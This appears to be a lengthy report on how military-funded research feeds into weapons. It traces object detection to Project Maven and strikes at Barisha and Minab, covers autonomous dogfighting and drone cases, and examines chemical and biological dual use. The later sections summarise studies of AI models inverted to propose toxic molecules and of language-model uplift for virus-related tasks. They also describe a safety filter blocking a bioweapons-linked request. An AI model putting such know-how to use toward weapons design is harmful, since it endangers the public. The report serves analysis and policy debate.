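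The figures from TRACES give an idea of how much the cut-off matters. Twenty years before an innovation, scientists had already completed about 70% of the non-mission events but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose that TRACES had looked back only 20 years. Out of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and 30% of those would remain, or 21. The other 30 were mission-oriented research and later development, and at least 62% of those would remain, or about 19. The non-mission share would then be at most

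21 / (21 + 19) ≈ 53%

The shorter look-back would reduce the share of non-mission research from 70% to about half, still far above 0.3%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the studies.

Hindsight counted only what a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked, so it left out any physics that both depended on. TRACES studied new products rather than successors to existing ones. It also stopped at the point of innovation, while Hindsight included the engineering that followed.

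Hindsight and TRACES also sorted events by different rules, and the TRACES teams had considerable freedom in applying theirs. Both studies gave every event the same weight, so in Hindsight the transistor counts no more than an improved way of making a metal part. Each study's findings suited its sponsor's budget, which is a reason to be careful with both.

Hindsight is more cautious than many people who have quoted it. It states that the study did not examine the role of basic science, and that someone ignorant of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids probably could not have invented the transistor. Its more limited conclusion, that defence research is most likely to be used when someone deliberately connects it to a military problem, has better support.

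Neither study shows what share of research ends up in weapons, because both started with successes and worked backwards. Hindsight estimated that the advances behind its 20 systems, including the work needed to make them usable, cost roughly $600 million of the $10 billion DoD had spent on research. That suggests a minimum of about 6% by cost, because DoD had many other weapons, but Hindsight described the estimate as good only to an order of magnitude. Finding the actual share would require following every grant from a complete list, including the failures.

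Later work has also started with weapons and traced them back to the research behind them. Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007), in *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, drew lessons from "Hindsight Revisited", which covered the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which reached full production.

The lags found in the 1960s may also be longer than those for AI. A programmer can add a published method to existing software within weeks, whereas a new alloy may need a new factory. Testing and buying the weapon still take time, so faster software development may not bring it into service sooner.

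### What patents can and cannot show

Patents offer a way to trace a set of papers forward to later inventions that cite them. The best-known example in AI is *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), which first appeared as a preprint in 2023. In the published version, Kalluri and colleagues began with about 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference and collected some 23,000 patents that cited them.

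In a close reading of a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, about 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents dealt with extracting data about people, including their bodies and the places they use. Automated searches of the full collection for surveillance terms showed that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Some of that rise must come from the growth of the conference. However, for most institutions whose papers led to patents, the majority of those papers led to surveillance patents, and this finding does not depend on growth.

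This is good evidence that ordinary academic work contributes to surveillance technology, and that this happens well beyond a few laboratories. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the study did not follow any patent into a weapon, and because surveillance includes shop cameras and patient monitoring as well as systems that can help an army find targets.

A patent's citation of a paper is limited evidence that the invention relied on it. An inventor may cite a paper because the invention depends on it, but a lawyer may also cite it to show how the invention differs, and a patent examiner may add it later. Many patents never become products. Other links leave no citation, because engineers can use published code without patenting anything, companies can keep methods secret, and governments can withhold sensitive patents from publication. Citation counts can therefore overstate some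 connections and miss others, and missed connections are probably more common in defence.

Patent citations can also measure movement between civilian and defence work. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) built networks of citations between AI patents in Europe and in Germany, and found little diffusion between the civilian and defence sectors. This differs less than it seems to from the result of Kalluri and colleagues, who measured links from academic papers to patents with a surveillance use, whoever owned them, rather than links between patents in two sectors. An arms maker that learns a technique from a conference paper, or by hiring its author, could add to Kalluri's count without appearing in Schmid's.

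### The October 2026 measures

In October 2026 DoD announced a group of measures to move research into use faster, in a release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. They follow a White House report from July, *Science: A New Golden Age*. An accompanying budget memo gave agencies with at least $3 billion in research and development authority 90 days to submit action plans, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*

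One measure is a broad agreement between DoD and NSF. Its first areas of interest include X-Labs, which are research organisations outside the usual university system; AI Forge, a $40 million scheme; and a network of "programmable cloud laboratories", automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. DoD plans to put $200 million into the cloud laboratories under a multi-year budget plan starting in fiscal 2028. The agreement commits the agencies to little, since the release says only that they "may identify opportunities" for joint work.

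UMBC's *NSF offers two new funding opportunities to secure and strengthen national defense* describes a joint call by NSF and the Army's ground vehicle research centre for work that will "transition knowledge products to empower U.S. Army capabilities". Erwin Gianchandani, who leads NSF's technology directorate, has defended letting military needs help set research topics. The Cipher Brief's *A Wartime Budget Without an Innovation Strategy* reports that he told a Washington audience that "it's okay for those use cases to come from the Department of War".

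NSF intends to keep a separate place for research without a planned use. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, said that calls for discovery research would not require applicants to address later development, and that separate translational programmes would handle moving results into use. Academics who apply for discovery grants should therefore not face a military relevance test like DoD's. But the administration's 2027 request would cut NSF's budget from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. If Congress agreed, researchers would have fewer civilian grants available, and DoD's money would matter more.

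A new Center for Defense Academic Research will run two programmes. One will support university teams and individual investigators working on basic scientific problems, with industry and venture capital firms as observers. The other, TRIAD, will pair academic teams with armed services laboratories to solve problems for the commands that conduct military operations. TRIAD closely matches the conditions that Hindsight associated with success, because the academics will know the military user's problem from the start. That knowledge will also make it harder for them to say that they could not have foreseen the use.

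DoD is also expanding the route through people. Its SMART scholarships cover tuition and a stipend, and in return recipients work for the department as civilians for as long as they were funded. This year's intake of more than 750 is the largest yet. A separate fellowship for doctoral students has no work requirement, and 90% of its graduates go into research and development jobs of some kind.

DoD has been losing experienced staff. *The Eighty-Year Bet* (Young, 2026) reports that a DoD review found the department's science and technology laboratories had lost about 14% of their workforce. According to the review, when government scientists leave, outside laboratories can lose the officials who know how to connect discoveries with military needs. New scholars will need years to replace them.

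Another scheme mentioned in the release is meant to put existing results to use. In January DoD, under its newer name, announced free licences for companies to evaluate patents from its laboratories (War Department, 2026). The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Department of Defense Launches Pilot Program Providing No-Fee Patent Licenses* (2026) puts the number of patents at about 400. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the licences last two years and allow either commercial or defence uses, and that officials were reviewing more than 50 applications by May. Officials hope that some "shelved" research will become products, thereby acknowledging that DoD has useful inventions nobody is using.

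A departmental review found that the measures DoD uses to judge its laboratories and the research centres it sponsors, such as counts of activities and rates of spending, do not show what a whole portfolio of research achieves. DoD will first test new measures at a few organisations, using different ones for different kinds of institution. It wants figures that auditors can check and that follow results over the long periods research takes. Tracing a sample of current weapons back to their origins, and a sample of old grants forward to their uses, would meet both aims. Project Hindsight traced 20 systems back to their origins in roughly 40 person-years, without today's digital records.

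## Target recognition and autonomous flight: research traced to weapons

Researchers usually name their funders in their papers, so anyone can trace part of the route from a grant to a weapon without access to military files. One route runs from image recognition to the targeting software that US forces used against Iran in 2026. Another runs from simulated dogfights to uncrewed combat aircraft, and a third from a university laboratory to an Army scouting drone. Most of the military money on these routes paid for applied research (6.2) or the later stages of building and fielding a system, with little going to basic research (6.1).

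### Teaching a computer to find objects

Software that picks out a lorry in drone video has to draw a box around the object and name it. Progress on this task, called object detection, had stalled by the early 2010s. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) revived it in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* with a method called R-CNN. An older program first suggested a couple of thousand regions of a picture that might contain something. R-CNN then squashed or stretched each region into a small square, ran it through a neural network and scored it for every type of object on the list. On a standard test it reached 54.2 out of 100, against 33.7 for the latest version of an established earlier method.

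The more important finding for later military users was that the network needed little specialised data. Girshick and colleagues first trained it on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and then on a much smaller set made for detection. The second step raised its detection score by eight points and, in one experiment, took 13 hours on a single graphics card. They predicted that the same method would work for many vision problems where labelled examples are scarce, a description that fits military imagery well.

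Girshick and colleagues tested R-CNN on everyday objects such as sofas, sheep and potted plants. Their paper's acknowledgements list two DARPA programmes, several NSF awards, a grant from DoD's MURI programme for university teams and support from Toyota. One of the DARPA programmes was Mind's Eye, which began with the 2010 call for a "smart camera" on an unmanned ground vehicle. A call with an obvious battlefield purpose therefore helped to pay for one of the field's most influential methods, although nobody can trace particular ideas to particular grants.

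A year later, *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced a dataset of everyday objects in cluttered scenes, which became a standard test for detectors. Microsoft paid for all of the labelling, which took workers more than 70,000 hours. ONR supported some of the researchers through what appears to be the same MURI grant.

ONR also part-funded *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), along with NSF and a private award. Its detector, YOLO, ran much faster than R-CNN because it processed the whole picture in one go. By 2018 the third version could process a small picture in 22 milliseconds, or about 45 a second, fast enough for live video.

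Redmon and Farhadi (2018) ended *YOLOv3* by asking what people would do with such detectors. They hoped for harmless uses like counting zebras, but pointed out that the military heavily funded vision research and had a record of killing people with new technology. According to a footnote, the Office of Naval Research and Google funded the author.

### Would civil money have produced the same method?

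*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) presented another fast detector about six months after YOLO and is a fairly good natural comparison. The project started as an internship at Google and continued at the University of North Carolina. The paper's acknowledgements list NSF grants and graphics cards from the chip maker NVIDIA, but no military funder. In Redmon and Farhadi's later comparison, SSD was as accurate as their small version of YOLOv3 but took three times as long per picture.

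SSD is not a fully independent comparison, because its reference list includes both R-CNN and the first YOLO paper. A citation does not prove dependence, but the SSD team probably learned something from them. Civil funding would most likely have led to fast detectors anyway, perhaps somewhat later. That fits the wider pattern of AI funding. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) describes AI as mostly funded and advanced by industry for civilian use, unlike other military technologies, which governments paid for and drove.

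None of these detectors was ready for a drone. The best evidence on their limits comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a review of an annual contest in labelling photographs. The winning network of 2014 made errors on 6.8% of a sample of 1,500 pictures, close to the 5.1% of a person who had practised on 500. A second person, who had practised on only 100, made errors on 12% of a smaller sample. About a fifth of the network's mistakes involved small or thin objects, but none of the first person's did. On detection, a combination of the best entries from three years of the contest scored 38.7 for man-made objects and 50.9 for natural ones. A drone camera mostly shows small man-made things from above, so a military buyer still had to collect its own pictures.

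### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The memo assigned the team to turn the department's enormous volume of data into usable intelligence. Its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State, starting with software that detects and classifies objects and alerts an analyst. The project involved very little research, none of it basic, and the team was to fit its software into existing programmes in 90-day sprints.

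In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the Maven team, called the state of the art in computer vision "stunning" and credited researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, along with $36 billion of commercial investment in the previous year. He did not name a particular network or paper, so his remarks connect the project to computer vision research in general, not to R-CNN or YOLO specifically.

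Cukor's team concentrated on 38 classes of object. Government analysts sorted and labelled the data with help from a labelling company. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the first training sets contained more than 150,000 labelled images and that the project cost about $70 million. Outside experts had advised DoD to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. The first algorithms reached analysts supporting real drone missions in early December 2017, just over six months after the project began.

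| Date | Step | Who paid | Stated purpose | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Mind's Eye call | DARPA | A camera for an unmanned ground vehicle that recognises actions | The DARPA call |
| 2013 | R-CNN | DARPA, MURI, NSF, Toyota | Better object detection | Girshick and colleagues |
| 2014 | COCO dataset | Microsoft, with ONR support for some researchers | Training and testing detectors on everyday scenes | Lin and colleagues |
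| 2015 | YOLO | ONR, NSF, a private award | Fast general-purpose detection | Redmon and colleagues |
| April 2017 | Maven founded | DoD | Automating analysis of drone video against Islamic State | Department of Defense memo |
| December 2017 | First operational use | DoD, about $70 million | Helping analysts keep up with the video | Allen |

A weapon was foreseeable from 2010 to anyone who answered the Mind's Eye call, but the people who labelled COCO's photographs had no such warning. By 2017 the military use was public, and Cukor said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". In the same talk he said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". In December 2017, Allen contrasted software that counts cars with the use of the same video to help decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore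 be attacked.

### Google leaves and Maven grows

DoD sought outside help with Project Maven from the beginning. Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* describes an October 2017 event where DoD told more than 300 people from industry and universities about the project. Google was already a partner. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to get out of the business of war, and Google withdrew from the project.

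*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Palantir, a data analytics company, then stepped in. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) lists Palantir among the project's partners at its launch, so the company may have taken over more of the work rather than joined as a newcomer. Either way, the protest changed the supplier but did not stop the project. Bowne's surveys and interviews with AI companies help to explain why. He found that most of the industry saw DoD as an attractive customer and that procurement rules were among the largest obstacles.

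Shabibi recounts how Maven's vehicle detection contributed to a deadly strike in October 2019 in Barisha, a Syrian village where US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the vehicle held three farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part became known only in 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson published a book on the project.

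This is the clearest documented link from image recognition to a death. A single case does not show how often Maven's detections led to strikes, and DoD keeps that figure secret. Airwars found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. Without a count of the strikes that relied on Maven, nobody can separate the software's effect from that of a more intense campaign.

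Toh and Ayoub describe how Maven then expanded beyond video to take in phone locations, social media, radar and infrared data, and how it went from a pilot to a "programme of record", which has its own long-term funding. US forces used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, puts the data and AI tools in one place for commanders. DoD plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024.

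### The war on Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after one month. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

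On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, and the Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials as saying at least 168 people died. DoD finished most of its investigation months ago but has not published it.

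The fullest account comes from officials involved in that investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite pictures showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Planners fed the old entry into Maven with many others, and Maven listed the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

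Accounts differ on what Maven contributed to the mistake. The officials said some staff at US Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that "humans — not AI" were to blame. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Cooper has said people make the final decision on what to strike, and adds that the reporting does not show AI choosing the school on its own.

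These positions contradict each other less than they seem to, because the software could have worked as specified while its users believed it did more. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven did not do this in February. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

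Blaming only people also ignores how Maven changed their working conditions. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Military Times reports that the system also used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The administration had asked for an overwhelming first blow, and planners used the speed to add targets, although faster paperwork can also leave more time for checking.

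Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also made cuts of about 90% to several teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school, and the officials could not say whether a review would have saved it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for civilian-protection features in their AI tools, so they do not get them.

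Probably very little of what happened at Minab goes back to the university laboratories of 2013. The accounts place the error in a database entry, and Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly an attack on coordinates someone had supplied. Image recognition matters to the wider system, although DoD's own data put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at only about 60%. The case for holding researchers responsible for the consequences of their work is much stronger for Barisha, where a detector picked out the vehicle, than for Minab, where a system that had grown out of a detection project processed a bad record very quickly.

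### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) had a military purpose from its first announcement, in May 2019, though DARPA presented it as research on trust. Its test problem was the dogfight, a close-range turning fight between aircraft. DARPA reasoned that pilots who saw software handle something so fast and dangerous would be more willing to rely on it elsewhere. In the announcement, DARPA also explained that this trust would let a pilot leave the manoeuvring to software and direct a large group of uncrewed aircraft. DARPA and every applicant could therefore foresee a weapon from the start.

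In August 2020, eight teams entered software in a tournament of simulated dogfights. The entry from Heron Systems, a small company, won, and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to nil. The software had learned largely by reinforcement learning, over an enormous number of simulated fights. The simulator also gave the software its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft has.

Moving from simulation to a real aircraft took more than two years. In December 2022 ACE software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, over Edwards Air Force Base in California. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced this in April 2024 and said that the safety pilots on board had not needed to take over. The simulated victory had left much work to do, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical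 software over 21 test flights.

Under DoD's definitions, testing a prototype in the air is advanced technology development (6.3), well beyond basic research. ACE did measure pilots' trust, which is a real scientific subject, but the word "trust" alone gives a poor idea of what DARPA was building.

ACE is linked to later weapons partly through people and companies. Shield AI, a defence start-up, bought Heron Systems in 2021 and later supplied autonomy software for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters and carry missiles. The Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones in April 2024, and both companies' prototypes flew in 2025. Toh and Ayoub put DoD's planned spending on the programme at $8.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. The purchase gave Heron's staff and technology a way into the new aircraft, but it does not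 prove that the aircraft use any of the 2020 dogfighting code.

Civil money largely paid for the learning method behind ACE, since companies and universities had spent years training software to play games. It would not have paid for the rest, because no civilian customer wants a program that wins dogfights. The X-62A, the test range and the safety procedures all belonged to the military. ACE therefore depended on its funder far more than object detection did.

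### From a car park to an Army drone

The MIT case began as basic research and led to a drone that carries no weapon. Around 2012 two graduate students in Nicholas Roy's robotics group, Adam Bry and Abraham Bachrach, flew a small fixed-wing aircraft at speed through an underground car park, where it could not receive GPS signals. On-board software worked out the aircraft's position many times a second by comparing measurements from a laser scanner and motion sensors with a map made beforehand. ONR supported the work through a MURI project on fast flight among obstacles. MURI counts as 6.1 funding, so the label "basic research" is formally correct, although it is easy to see why a navy would want aircraft that can avoid trees and buildings.

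Bry and Bachrach later worked on Google's delivery drones, and in 2014 they founded Skydio with Matt Donahoe. Venture capital funded its first product, a 2018 consumer camera drone that followed a runner or cyclist through woodland while avoiding obstacles. In February 2022 the Army chose a Skydio model for its short-range reconnaissance programme, which gives small units drones to scout nearby terrain. In 2024 the Army chose a different company for the programme's next round.

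The strongest link between the ONR-funded research and Skydio's drone is two of the company's founders, who trained on ONR money and practised on a hard version of the problem. ONR did not pay for the product, and the technology changed considerably, because the consumer drone used cameras instead of a laser and had no map to start from. Civil money was already going into self-driving cars and delivery drones, which need many of the same methods, so another company would very likely have built a similar drone without ONR's funding.

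The military use became foreseeable in stages. In 2012, a drone that could fly indoors without GPS was an obvious scouting tool, especially given who funded the research. Use as a weapon was a more distant prospect, and the Army's version was still unarmed. But soldiers can use a scouting drone to find a target and pass its position to artillery, so even an unarmed drone can be part of an attack.

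## Chemical and biological defence: when a protective tool can also design a threat

Governments funded target recognition and dogfighting software to develop military systems. Research on chemical and biological defence aims to protect people, but its tools can also help someone design a chemical or biological agent.

### What a protective model has to learn

Drug designers use software to predict which chemicals will harm the body. It scores each candidate, and the designers keep those that look safe. Someone looking for harmful chemicals could sort the same list in reverse. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people need the same information to make a biological weapon as to make an antidote or a vaccine.

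Some protective tools are easier for an attacker to misuse than others. A model that forecasts how a virus might escape a vaccine helps scientists prepare a better vaccine, but it also points to changes that would make the virus harder to stop. An alarm that only reports "dangerous" or "safe" reveals much less, although someone who can query it many times may learn what it misses. A finished antidote usually reveals little beyond its own recipe. The risk therefore depends more on what a project's software produces and who can run it than on whether the project is called defensive.

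### The 2022 toxicity exercise

The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company that had been invited to speak about the misuse of AI at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series that Switzerland began in 2014. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes the series as a way to monitor how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The host, Spiez Laboratory, is the Swiss defence department's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

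The company already had software that invents new molecules, normally by rewarding useful biological activity and penalising predicted toxicity. For the talk, the scientists changed it to reward both. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reported that in less than six hours the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the score they had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data. Others were unfamiliar, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than the known ones. The scientists wrote that they had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never thought of this kind of misuse.

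They made none of the molecules, did not check whether or how a chemist could make them, and left the details of the method out of the published article. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the new molecules were very unlike the compounds the software had learned from, which is when such predictions tend to be least reliable. The rediscovery of known agents is better evidence than these figures that the search had reached dangerous kinds of molecule.

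But an attacker does not need AI to rediscover a known agent. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already had enough of them. That is a fair reply to the more alarmed press coverage, but a weaker one to another of the scientists' concerns, that software might find ways around government chemical watch lists, which work best against threats somebody has already thought of.

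The article's acknowledgements list no military funder. The US National Institutes of Health, a civilian agency, had paid for some of the company's software development, so military money was not what made the tool reversible. The Swiss defence department's laboratory prompted the work by raising a question that neither the company nor its civilian funder had asked, and one of the laboratory's staff was a co-author in a personal capacity.

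### What newer models have added

Since 2022 the evidence has come mostly from biology. It concerns both AI design models, which scientists train directly on genetic or protein data, and general language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI models had designed complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Viruses of this type do not infect people, but the scientists built and tested their designs, which Urbina and colleagues never did. Doing the same with a human virus would be much harder, because people are more complicated hosts than bacteria and nobody can safely test hundreds of designs on them. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy still expects specialised models to matter more than chatbots, whose net effect on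 risk he considers fairly limited so far, according to a New York Times analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos.

General-purpose AI models can now answer difficult biology questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners with in silico research, which is done entirely by computer. Novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The study recruited only ten people without a scientific background for the written tests and 47 with one for the programming tasks.

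On a virology test used in the study, the novices with AI scored 28%, while about three dozen experts who had taken parts of it averaged 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). The novices' lower score may partly reflect their use of older models, but it also suggests that they did not know how to get the best out of the software.

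### Novices in a laboratory

Answering biology questions is very different from getting an experiment to work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual biological safety filters. The others had only the ordinary internet.

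Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that AI's effect on the completion rate was very uncertain, with a margin of error ranging from a cut of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. People with AI got further through almost every intermediate stage. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

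Many people took this as evidence that hands-on skill was the barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found another cause. One task began with choosing materials, which needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the practical work with a choice and method that could succeed, and 12 of them succeeded. That raises the success rate at the practical stage from about 21% to as much as 41%. People who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is probably an overestimate for the whole group.

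Much of the trouble, then, was bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Nobody has yet shown that this lets more novices finish, but the 2025 result is a poor guide to the help a beginner could get now.

Experienced scientists may gain more from AI agents than novices because they can give hints that novices cannot. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), agents had to decide what a drug-discovery or genomics laboratory should do next, using real records with the actual decision removed. The best two met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

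Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. According to passages of its September 2026 report quoted by The Western Journal, it no longer gives that assurance for its current models. It has also restricted a wide range of biological questions in its newer models.

### The treaty's test of purpose

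Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge intent. Anthropic described five cases of research that might have supported biological weapons. In one, someone wanted help with a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked them to a military research institute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. The company could not determine whether the research in these cases was legitimate, The New York Times reported, because the same science can lead to vaccines.

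International law also judges biological agents by purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, contains no list of forbidden organisms. Its first article, as quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of a dangerous agent to test a vaccine. It has no such justification for keeping far more than the tests could need, or a type that no vaccine or treatment work would require.

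The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons and delivery equipment built to spread biological agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It also forbids states to develop biological weapons, but does not define where research ends and development begins. This matters for AI because a design on a computer is neither an agent nor a stockpile, and whether making one breaks the treaty depends heavily on what its maker intends to do with it.

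The chemical weapons treaty applies a similar test, since it lets states work with toxic chemicals for protective purposes, but it also has inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had about 500 staff in 2018, while the biological treaty had a handful of administrators, according to UN News' *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons 'laboratories', UN forum hears* (2018). The biological treaty does not require its members to let anyone check what they hold.

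Defensive and offensive programmes can look very similar from outside. Both need secure laboratories, dangerous organisms, animal tests and people who understand how diseases spread, and they tend to keep some results secret. Large stocks or equipment for filling munitions would be better signs of an offensive programme, but design work on a computer produces neither.

Governments have good historical reason to distrust each other. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that US agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant made from commercial parts. Officials said they were studying the threat. Arms control experts disagreed about whether copying a bomb, even for defence, was compatible with the clause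 on delivery.

Such work can also lead a rival to expand its own. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017) calls this the "spiral model", in which attempts to anticipate an adversary's capabilities create a security dilemma. It gives a DARPA programme that had just begun as its example of one that others could use to cause harm.

### Insect Allies

DARPA announced Insect Allies in November 2016 and put more than $27 million into it. The programme used genetic engineering rather than AI, but it led to an unusually public argument about the treaty's test of purpose. Farmers normally settle a crop's genes when they plant the seed, but DARPA wanted insects to carry modified viruses that would give plants already growing in a field new traits within a single season. DARPA's *Insect Allies* describes the aim as defending the food supply against drought,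 frost, disease and especially threats introduced by "state or non-state actors".

In *Agricultural research, or a new bioweapon system?* (2018), Reeves, Voeneky and colleagues doubted that the programme could do much for American farming or in emergencies. Above all, they questioned why it needed insects to spread the viruses, when spraying would be easier to control. In the Max Planck Society's *A step towards biological warfare with insects?* (2018), Guy Reeves added that it is much easier to kill or sterilise a plant by gene editing than to make it resist insects or weedkiller. A working method would therefore be useful to an attacker sooner than to a farmer.

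Critics of DARPA's insect programme wrote that people might see it as an effort to develop biological agents and a means of delivering them for hostile purposes, which would breach the Biological Weapons Convention if true. The law professor Silja Vöneky said that a breach would depend on whether DARPA's stated reasons were plausible. The critics also feared that other countries would start similar work whether or not the programme succeeded.

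DARPA rejected the article as misleading and inaccurate, and complained that its critics had never asked for information. Blake Bextine, who managed the programme, told Gizmodo that DARPA was "not producing biological weapons". He accepted that the technology could have dual uses and said this was why DARPA had set the programme up as open, university-led fundamental research, with regulators and ethicists taking part. The teams could publish their results, and all the work took place in closed laboratories and greenhouses. The new traits would wear off, and scientists could engineer the insects to die after a day. DARPA defended its choice of insects by saying that farmers lacked the infrastructure to spray the viruses.

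That last answer was the least convincing. Jason Delborne of North Carolina State University, an expert on the social effects of genetic engineering, pointed out that American farms already have spraying equipment. Insects make more sense for a fast response over a wide area, or in places without such equipment, and DARPA's funding call mentioned agriculture "domestically and abroad". But a military planner would value the same advantages. Fred Gould, an entomologist at the same university, put the odds of any of it working at "pretty close to zero" in AP's *Scientists* (2018).

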